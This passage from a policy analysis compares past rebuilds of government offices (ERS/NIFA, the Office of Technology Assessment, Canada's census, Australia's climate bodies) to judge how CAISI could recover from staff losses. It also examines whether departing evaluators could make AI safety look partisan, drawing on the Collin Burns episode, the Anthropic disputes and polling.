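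That team was about the size of one of CAISI's, and its collapse caused a delay of only about two months. But NIFA could borrow budget staff from many federal offices, while hardly any office could lend CAISI a biologist who knows how to test an AI model.

The agencies also ran short of people to do the hiring. Between 2018 and 2020 the number of managers and supervisors fell from 32 to 20 at ERS and from 38 to 25 at NIFA, and officials told GAO that this slowed recruitment. NIFA later hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021 and May 2022, and thought that offering remote work had brought in more candidates. CAISI cannot do the same at present because it requires staff to work in person.

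The recovery did not last. In June 2026 more than 50 organisations complained to Congress about new staff cuts at the department's research agencies, including ERS and NIFA, according to *Concerns Grow Over USDA Research Workforce Changes* (Martin, 2026). By August the department was preparing for heavy staff turnover in another round of relocations, according to *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026).

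### The Office of Technology Assessment

When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, the office had around 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could legally reopen the office with a line in a spending bill.

Members of Congress have tried several times to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2019, for example, the House Appropriations Committee set aside $6 million to restart it, but the final bill left the money out. GAO had been producing its own technology assessments since 2002, and it set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. This gave Congress some of what it had lost, but it also gave sceptics a reason not to pay for a second office. If CAISI closed, the National Security Agency's work on cyber testing could similarly replace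 part of what was lost and give sceptics a reason not to pay for rebuilding the rest.

This case is discouraging for anyone who hopes a statute will protect CAISI. The law preserved the office's name and powers for more than thirty years, but its staff had scattered and nobody with a budget had a strong enough reason to replace them.

### Canada's long-form census

Canada's recovery was much faster, mainly because the country had lost little of its ability to run a census. In 2010 Stephen Harper's Conservative government replaced the compulsory long questionnaire, which went to a sample of households, with a voluntary survey for 2011. The head of Statistics Canada, Munir Sheikh, resigned in protest. The response rate fell from about 94% in 2006 to under 69%, and the agency withheld results for more than 1,000 small communities because too few people there had answered.

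Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the election of 19 October 2015. On 5 November, the day after taking office, the new government announced that the long-form census would return. The following May, about 98% of the households that received it responded.

Building a census organisation would have taken more than six months, but Canada still had one. Statistics Canada had kept running the short census, had carried out the voluntary survey, and was already preparing another for 2016. The government had to restore the legal obligation to answer, but it did not need to recruit a new team of statisticians.

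CAISI's publication halt would be similarly easy to reverse. CAISI is in one respect better placed than Canada was, because it has kept testing models and still has results to publish, whereas nobody can now collect the answers that Canadians did not give in 2011. If the testing stopped, the gap would be as permanent as Canada's, since some models would go out of use before anyone examined them.

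### Australia's Climate Commission leaves government

Australia is the most useful case because one government tried to abolish two climate bodies at once, and their people between them took both courses open to CAISI's staff. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won power in September 2013, promising to dismantle the previous Labor government's climate policies. Labor had created the Climate Commission to explain climate science to the public and the Climate Change Authority to advise the government on matters such as emissions targets.

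No law established Australia's Climate Commission, so Tony Abbott's government was able to abolish it the day after taking office. Several of its members, including the scientists Tim Flannery and Lesley Hughes, relaunched it within days as a charity, the Climate Council. The public gave about A$1 million in the first week.

More than a decade later, the Climate Council is still active, and its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2026) still describes it as independent and community-funded. Its *Directors' report* (2023) gives a surplus of about A$1.6 million for the year to June 2023. It gives the same figure, to the dollar, for the year before, so one of the two is probably a mistake. A surplus of that size would still be about half of the Climate Change Authority's funding before its revival.

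The members who left therefore kept working on the same subject with the same colleagues, and kept speaking publicly, with hardly any interruption. Their work was particularly suited to this because explaining published science to the public requires neither official powers nor secret information, and people will donate to support it.

### The Climate Change Authority survives with ten staff

Abbott could not close the Climate Change Authority so easily, because it existed by law. *Budget Review October 2022–23 Index* (Satherley and Smith 2022) records two attempts to abolish it in 2013–14. According to RenewEconomy's *Ignored by government, shrunk by resignations*, both failed because the government lacked the votes in the Senate, where it had made a deal with Clive Palmer, the leader of a small party.

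The government could still shrink the Climate Change Authority. Its staff fell 69%, from 32 in 2012–13 to 10 by the 2022 election, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *Restore the role of the Climate Change Authority* (2022). RenewEconomy's *Labor gets to work restoring Climate Change Authority but concerns remain* reported a fall to 10 per cent of the former number, which the official figures contradict. RenewEconomy may have confused ten people with ten per cent. The article also says the Authority was so short of staff that it paid consultants and lawyers to write reports on important subjects, such as carbon farming.

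The Climate Change Authority's leadership also changed. The law provides for nine part-time members to oversee its advice, and many of the original members left in protest or frustration. In 2021 Scott Morrison's government appointed Grant King, a former gas company executive, as chair. The Australia Institute's *What's next for the Climate Change Authority* (2022) argues that Abbott failed to abolish the Authority but Morrison succeeded in distorting its role. The think tank favours stronger climate policy, but the appointment shows that an office can survive in law and still be run by people who doubt its mission.

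### Which body the new government used

Labor returned to power in May 2022 and chose to rebuild Australia's Climate Change Authority. The Climate Change Act, passed that September, required the Authority to advise on the government's annual climate statement to parliament and on future emissions targets. The October budget gave it another A$42.6 million over four years, according to the Authority's *2022-23 Budget outcome a boost to the Authority* (2022), about three times the A$14.3 million that the Parliamentary Budget Office had estimated for restoring the old headcount.

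The budget more than tripled the Authority's annual resources, from A$3.2 million to A$10.2 million, and forecast that its average staffing would rise from 11 to 38 for the year to June 2023. The increase of 27 is nearly the size of CAISI's whole staff, but filling the jobs may have taken longer than forecast.

The Climate Change Authority quickly resumed producing advice. It delivered its first annual progress advice in late 2022, about six months after the election and probably before most of the new staff had settled in. The second, in October 2023, made 42 recommendations (Climate Change Authority, *2023 Annual Progress Advice Report*, 2023).

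The Authority took longer over a larger task, its advice on Australia's 2035 emissions target. In 2023 it expected to finish the advice in late 2024, but it was still on the agenda in August 2025. Lack of staff was not necessarily the cause of the delay, as the Authority also wanted time to consider what Donald Trump's election meant for other countries' climate policies.

The new government was slower to change the leadership than the budget. In October 2022 RenewEconomy's *Labor spends big to restore defenestrated Climate Authority and international diplomacy* questioned why people from fossil-fuel companies still held important positions at the authority. King remained chair until 2024, when Matt Kean, a former conservative state treasurer who supports strong climate action, replaced him. A new president could act much faster at CAISI, where the commerce secretary can replace the director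 at any time.

The Climate Council supplied expertise but did not take over any of this official work. Lesley Hughes left government when the Commission closed and was still a director of the Council in 2022–23. She returned through the Authority, which had survived, and was attending its meetings as a member by August 2025, according to the Climate Change Authority's *Authority Meeting Outcomes* (2025).

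The case does not show that staying was simply better than leaving. The Climate Council was set up to inform the public, and a government looking for advice on targets would probably have turned to an official body anyway. The Authority also owed its survival more to the Senate than to its staff. It is unclear how many of the ten people still there in 2022 had been there in 2013, so the case is better evidence for keeping an office open than for any one person staying in it.

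The surviving office may also have saved only a modest amount of time. When Labor first created the Authority, it opened about eight months after parliament approved it in November 2011. A government starting again in 2022 might have needed about as long, plus time to draft a law. That delay would have been a nuisance for climate advice, but a president facing a dangerous AI model would find it much harder to wait.

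### What the faster recoveries had in common

In every quick recovery, part of the organisation was still working when the rebuilding began. Only the law establishing the Office of Technology Assessment remained, and that was not enough to revive it. But a recovery may need fairly few experienced people. When ERS and NIFA had largely recovered their output in 2021, about 27% of their staff had been there for more than two years. In an office of thirty, that would be about eight people, or one or two for each of CAISI's six teams.

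Clear political backing also seems to matter. Australia's government gave the Authority new duties and the money for them within five months of the election. At CISA, the secretary promised to hire but the proposed budget included cuts, and most of the staffing gap remained after months of recruiting.

Legal duties helped protect particular kinds of work. ERS kept producing its required forecasts while its other research suffered, and the Authority's new duties gave its staff specific work to produce every year. If CAISI were similarly required to send Congress an annual assessment of frontier models, even a hostile administration would have a reason to keep a few people who could write it.

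CAISI would probably recover more slowly than an office that employs economists or policy analysts, because good evaluators are scarcer. Even the Tech Force, which had plenty of interested people, took most of a year to place its first 500 recruits.

As a rough guide, the Authority's forecast implied full staffing about 13 months after the election, while ERS and NIFA took up to 33 months. If rebuilding began on 20 January 2029, those intervals would end in February 2030 and October 2031. Useful work could start much earlier if enough of the old team remained.

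### Why famous cases can mislead

These six cases are not a random sample. People remember the Canadian census because it returned so quickly, and the Office of Technology Assessment because it never came back. GAO studied ERS and NIFA because members of Congress asked it to. An office that lost half its specialists one by one, without announcement or protest, would be much less likely to leave a record that could be compared with these.

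The cases also can't show that surviving staff caused the faster recoveries. Governments may keep more staff in offices they dislike less, and those offices may be easier to rebuild for the same reason. Harper's government still wanted a census, and the Agriculture Department still wanted economic research when it moved the researchers, but Congress in 1995 wanted to eliminate the Office of Technology Assessment.

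Federal personnel records would allow a fairer test. Researchers could identify every technical office that lost more than a third of its staff in one year, whether or not anyone complained, and follow each for five years. They would need to separate offices the government meant to shrink permanently from those it later tried to restore. The sample would probably include many more offices that never recovered, because most would have had no election promise or national scandal to prompt rebuilding.

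## Whether leaving makes AI safety look like one party's cause

Australia's Climate Change Authority shrank under one party and grew under the other because the two had taken opposite sides on climate policy. If American politicians divided over AI testing in the same way, CAISI could be cut or rebuilt whenever the presidency changed parties. Officials who leave government could unintentionally speed up partisan coding, the process by which people come to see a subject as belonging to one party.

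Leaving could make AI safety look like one party's cause if officials who served one president take jobs at organisations with ties to that president's party. Politicians on the other side would notice, and begin to treat first those organisations and then the whole field as part of the opposition. They would then distrust anyone with a similar background, including evaluators who stayed in government and outsiders hoping to join. Those who left would be little affected, because they would already have new jobs.

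Even before 2025, critics could argue that AI safety was one party's cause, because Georgetown's centre had helped to staff the Biden White House. Most of the recent argument is about Anthropic.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the war secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared it a supply chain risk, according to Fox News. In April Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing (Fortune, 2026). That same month the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run CAISI.

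The Washington Post reported that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his departure to his ties to the company and says he held the job for four days. In an August letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Ro Khanna also gives four days but says only that "many believe" hostility to Anthropic was behind the departure.

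*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the conservative Daily Signal on 23 April, gives the Commerce Department's version. In this version, the department had picked Burns but selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to a note under the article, an earlier version said Burns was leaving CAISI. In July, the Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) repeated the account that Burns had still been onboarding.

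The two accounts can be reconciled, because someone in their first week can hold a post and still be onboarding. They differ mainly over the reason. The department praised Fall's scientific leadership but did not explain why it had changed its mind about someone it had just chosen. The Post did explain this, and nothing the department said contradicts its explanation.

Party loyalty can't explain all of the turnover at the top of CAISI, though. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House also forced out Fall, who had served in Trump's first administration. The distrust of Anthropic also had limits. Mitchell mentions that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model when the government turned away the company's former researcher.

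### Anthropic and the Biden officials

Burns had come to government from a company, but Anthropic's critics were already complaining about people who moved the other way. The Daily Beast names three Biden officials who joined or advised Anthropic: Elizabeth Kelly, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Kelly came directly from the AI Safety Institute, the office that became CAISI, where she had been the first director.

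Two people familiar with the matter told The Information that such hires "aggravated" Trump officials working on AI. In June 2025 the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, but it then called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was frightening people into accepting rules that would hold back its smaller competitors. Days later he wrote that the company had set out "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

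Sacks turned to Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials on 1 March 2026, two days after Trump's order against the company. He was responding to a clip of the investor Marc Andreessen claiming in 2024 that Biden officials wanted to confine AI to a few large companies under government control. Sacks agreed, and added that "those Biden AI staffers" had gone to Anthropic as soon as they left government. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reported that the post drew nearly 60 million views. Sacks did not distinguish between officials who had tested models and those who had written policy.

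Anthropic had answered the previous autumn. Its chief executive wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that every major AI company hires policy experts from both parties, and that Anthropic chooses people for their expertise, integrity and competence. He pointed to the former Trump officials on its advisory council and to the company's praise for the AI Action Plan. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, his co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas.

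Fox News later reviewed Anthropic's staff and named four people in policy or communications who had worked for Democrats and three who had worked for Republicans. That split is fairly even, though the list was incomplete. Chris Liddell, a former Trump official, sits on the company's board, and Josh Hodges, a Republican on its advisory council, objected to "cutting off America's world-leading AI company over vibes". But Heck had used the hashtag "#DumpTrump" in 2020, and one such post would be enough for a critic looking for evidence of bias. The company has also kept hiring people with Democratic backgrounds. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* reports that its new head of global affairs, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was an aide in Obama's White House.

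### A guide to the career cost of donations

Some people in AI safety were already trying to work out how much being associated with a party can hurt a career. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* appeared on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, no later than 20 October 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman reposted it that day on the forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, noting that someone else wrote it. The guide therefore predates the Pentagon's break with Anthropic by about four months and the removal of Burns by about six.

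The guide's author is not a policy specialist but consulted about seven people who were. Donations to candidates are public, and the White House personnel office checks them when it fills political posts. The author had heard of someone who lost a fairly important appointment over a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier, but knew of no such case in the career civil service, where screening by donation is illegal. The author considers donations a minor factor for technical jobs below leadership level, and guesses that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes a civil service job about 20% harder to get.

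The guide includes a quiz for deciding who should avoid donating to Democrats. The author thinks anyone who scores 11 or more would fit a Republican administration so well that they should keep that option open. The following items are the most relevant to an evaluator.

| Item in the quiz | Points |
|---|---|
| Holds a security clearance | +4 |
| Has none, but expects to be able to get one | +2 |
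| Has given to Democrats as an adult, or to a prominent anti-Trump Republican | −1 |
| Has given to Clinton, Biden or Harris | A further −2 |
| Has given Democrats at least $1,000 | A further −1 |
| Has given to Democrats in the last four years | A further −1 |
| Has an obvious public link to effective altruism or AI safety | −1 |
| Has worked at an organisation strongly tied to either | A further −1 |
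| That organisation has a reputation for "doomer" views more than technical work | A further −1 |
| Has industry credentials, such as two years at a big AI company | +1 |

Someone who gave Kamala Harris $25 in 2024 would lose four points, as many as a security clearance adds. An evaluator could lose four points without donating, by letting a clearance lapse and joining METR. The lapse would lose them two points if they could get another clearance, and joining METR would probably lose them two more.

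The author calls the quiz "kind of silly" because some factors multiply instead of adding up. The point it gives for experience at a big AI company is also outdated, since six months later that experience seems to be why Burns lost his job.

The guide says that a public link to effective altruism or AI safety could be a bigger obstacle to government work than party affiliation, and that this was also true under Biden. If so, some of the distrust isn't partisan, and a change of president would not remove it.

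The guide records several objections from experts, who say more people should protect their chances of joining the government if executive branch work matters far more than donations, or if technical research achieves less than its practitioners hope. Another objection is that the government might one day need many AI specialists at once and refuse to relax its screening. The author has some sympathy with the opposite complaint, that keeping quiet to please an administration is a little like giving in to blackmail.

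Readers disagreed too. One thought such careful calculation was typical of Democrats and might put Republicans off more than the donation would. Another replied that Republican staffers calculate just as carefully. A further comment imagined a few hundred donors known in Washington for caring only about AI, whatever a candidate's party, and added that such a group was already known there, "arguably in a bad way". On the day of Stein-Perlman's repost, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* was asking the same community to fund a Democrat.

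### Support across the parties

Voters are much less divided than the people who screen appointees. The figures below come from three polls: Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*; and *Trump and AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters in September.

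| Source | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 points |
| Miami Herald | Support formal review of the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | Not given | 64% | 12 points |
| *Trump and AI* | Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% | 7 points |
| *Trump and AI* | Approve of Trump's handling of AI | 4% | 15% | 40% | 36 points |

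Republicans and Democrats are 7 to 13 points apart on what to do about AI, but 36 points apart on how Trump has handled it. Even on that question, 42% of Republicans were not sure.

Navigator Research is a progressive polling group and the AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, so the wording of their polls may have raised the support they found. The same caution applies to a May poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in which 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% none, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). But Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, found in September that 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, close to Navigator's 66% (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*).

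The Rasmussen survey also found that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. This is an early sign that AI safety is becoming associated with one party, because the advantage gives Democrats a reason to campaign on it. Lori Trahan's December article already presented AI rules as something Democrats would deliver. Republicans may also accept testing for different reasons than Democrats do. A Politico poll summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) found that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep America's lead over China, even though 63% of all respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

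Republicans in Congress have backed testing as well. Ted Budd defended CAISI's reports on Chinese models, and every Republican who voted on Jay Obernolte's bill in committee supported it. In December 2025, about six weeks after Sacks attacked Chhabra's employer, Chhabra, one of the former officials whom critics had in mind, appeared before a Republican-chaired Senate subcommittee to discuss competition with China (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

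State laws are weaker evidence of agreement. Republican governors in Texas and Utah have signed AI laws, but these mostly ban particular harmful uses or require disclosure. The three laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models all come from states with Democratic governors.

### What the critics were reacting to

The worst attacks on Anthropic came during disputes over regulation and a contract, not when it hired Biden officials, which suggests the hiring wasn't the main cause of the hostility. In October 2025 Anthropic and Sacks disagreed about state regulation, and in February 2026 the company was fighting the Pentagon over its contract. Sacks brought up the hires during the Pentagon dispute. By the end of March, according to MRC Free Speech America, he said his past differences with the company were mainly about policy, because it wanted developers to need Washington's permission to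 release new models.

Critics can also point to the political activity of the company's leaders and backers. Fox News reports that Amodei endorsed Harris in 2024 and has donated extensively to Democrats, and that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly gave $38 million to a group supporting Harris. A CAISI evaluator changing jobs could not do as much to make AI safety look like one party's cause.

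At CAISI, the administration kept Paul Christiano and other staff from the Biden years, but reportedly removed Burns as director because his last employer was Anthropic. Service under Biden evidently did not disqualify testers, though the comparison with Burns is rough because a director attracts far more scrutiny than an engineer.

Departures probably still give critics material for political attacks. Sacks could not have written his March post if the Biden officials had gone to several different employers. Suspicion can also spread to people who never worked for Anthropic. After the company took its models offline in June 2026, it enlisted an outside cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *They screwed us*. That gave officials who disliked the expert's technical opinion a political reason to ignore it.

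### Where an evaluator could go

Moving to a national laboratory probably looks the least partisan. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore work for every president, and a job there can preserve a security clearance. Moving to a university or a large contractor such as Booz Allen is also fairly unlikely to look partisan.

METR isn't affiliated with a party, but an official would know from its name that the applicant comes from the AI safety world. Some White House officials already think that groups like METR are too close to the leading companies. The public may see this differently, since 48% of Navigator's respondents put independent experts among the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, more than chose any other group.

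The new state offices offer ordinary public jobs, but all three are in Democratic states. Joining a think tank that serves one party means openly taking a side, which does no harm if that party wins. Anthropic is the riskiest AI company to join under this administration, especially for anyone senior. A Democratic president in 2029 might not object to hiring someone who had worked there, though conflict-of-interest rules would still apply. Until then, colleagues still at CAISI would bear the burden of being associated with the company through the person who left.

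The number of people who leave also matters, because one engineer moving to Anthropic is unlikely to attract attention, but ten would give critics a new list of names. This is a reason for evaluators not to move together, even though doing so could help keep their team's shared habits alive.

### How to detect an effect

Existing polls could provide a first test. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, a period that includes Trump's order against Anthropic and Sacks's post. Researchers could compare Republicans' answers from before and after 27 February. The sample has perhaps 400 Republicans, so only a large shift would be detectable, and it would reflect the whole dispute as much as the hiring.

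An experiment could separate the causes better. Researchers would send Republican congressional staff the same proposal for testing AI models and randomly vary only the author's career. Some staff would read that the author still works at CAISI, some that the author left for a national laboratory, and some that the author left for Anthropic. In each group, half would read that the author joined the government under Biden and half under Trump. If staff rated the proposal lower when the author had moved to Anthropic but not when the author had moved to the laboratory, they would be reacting to the company rather than to the author's leaving government.
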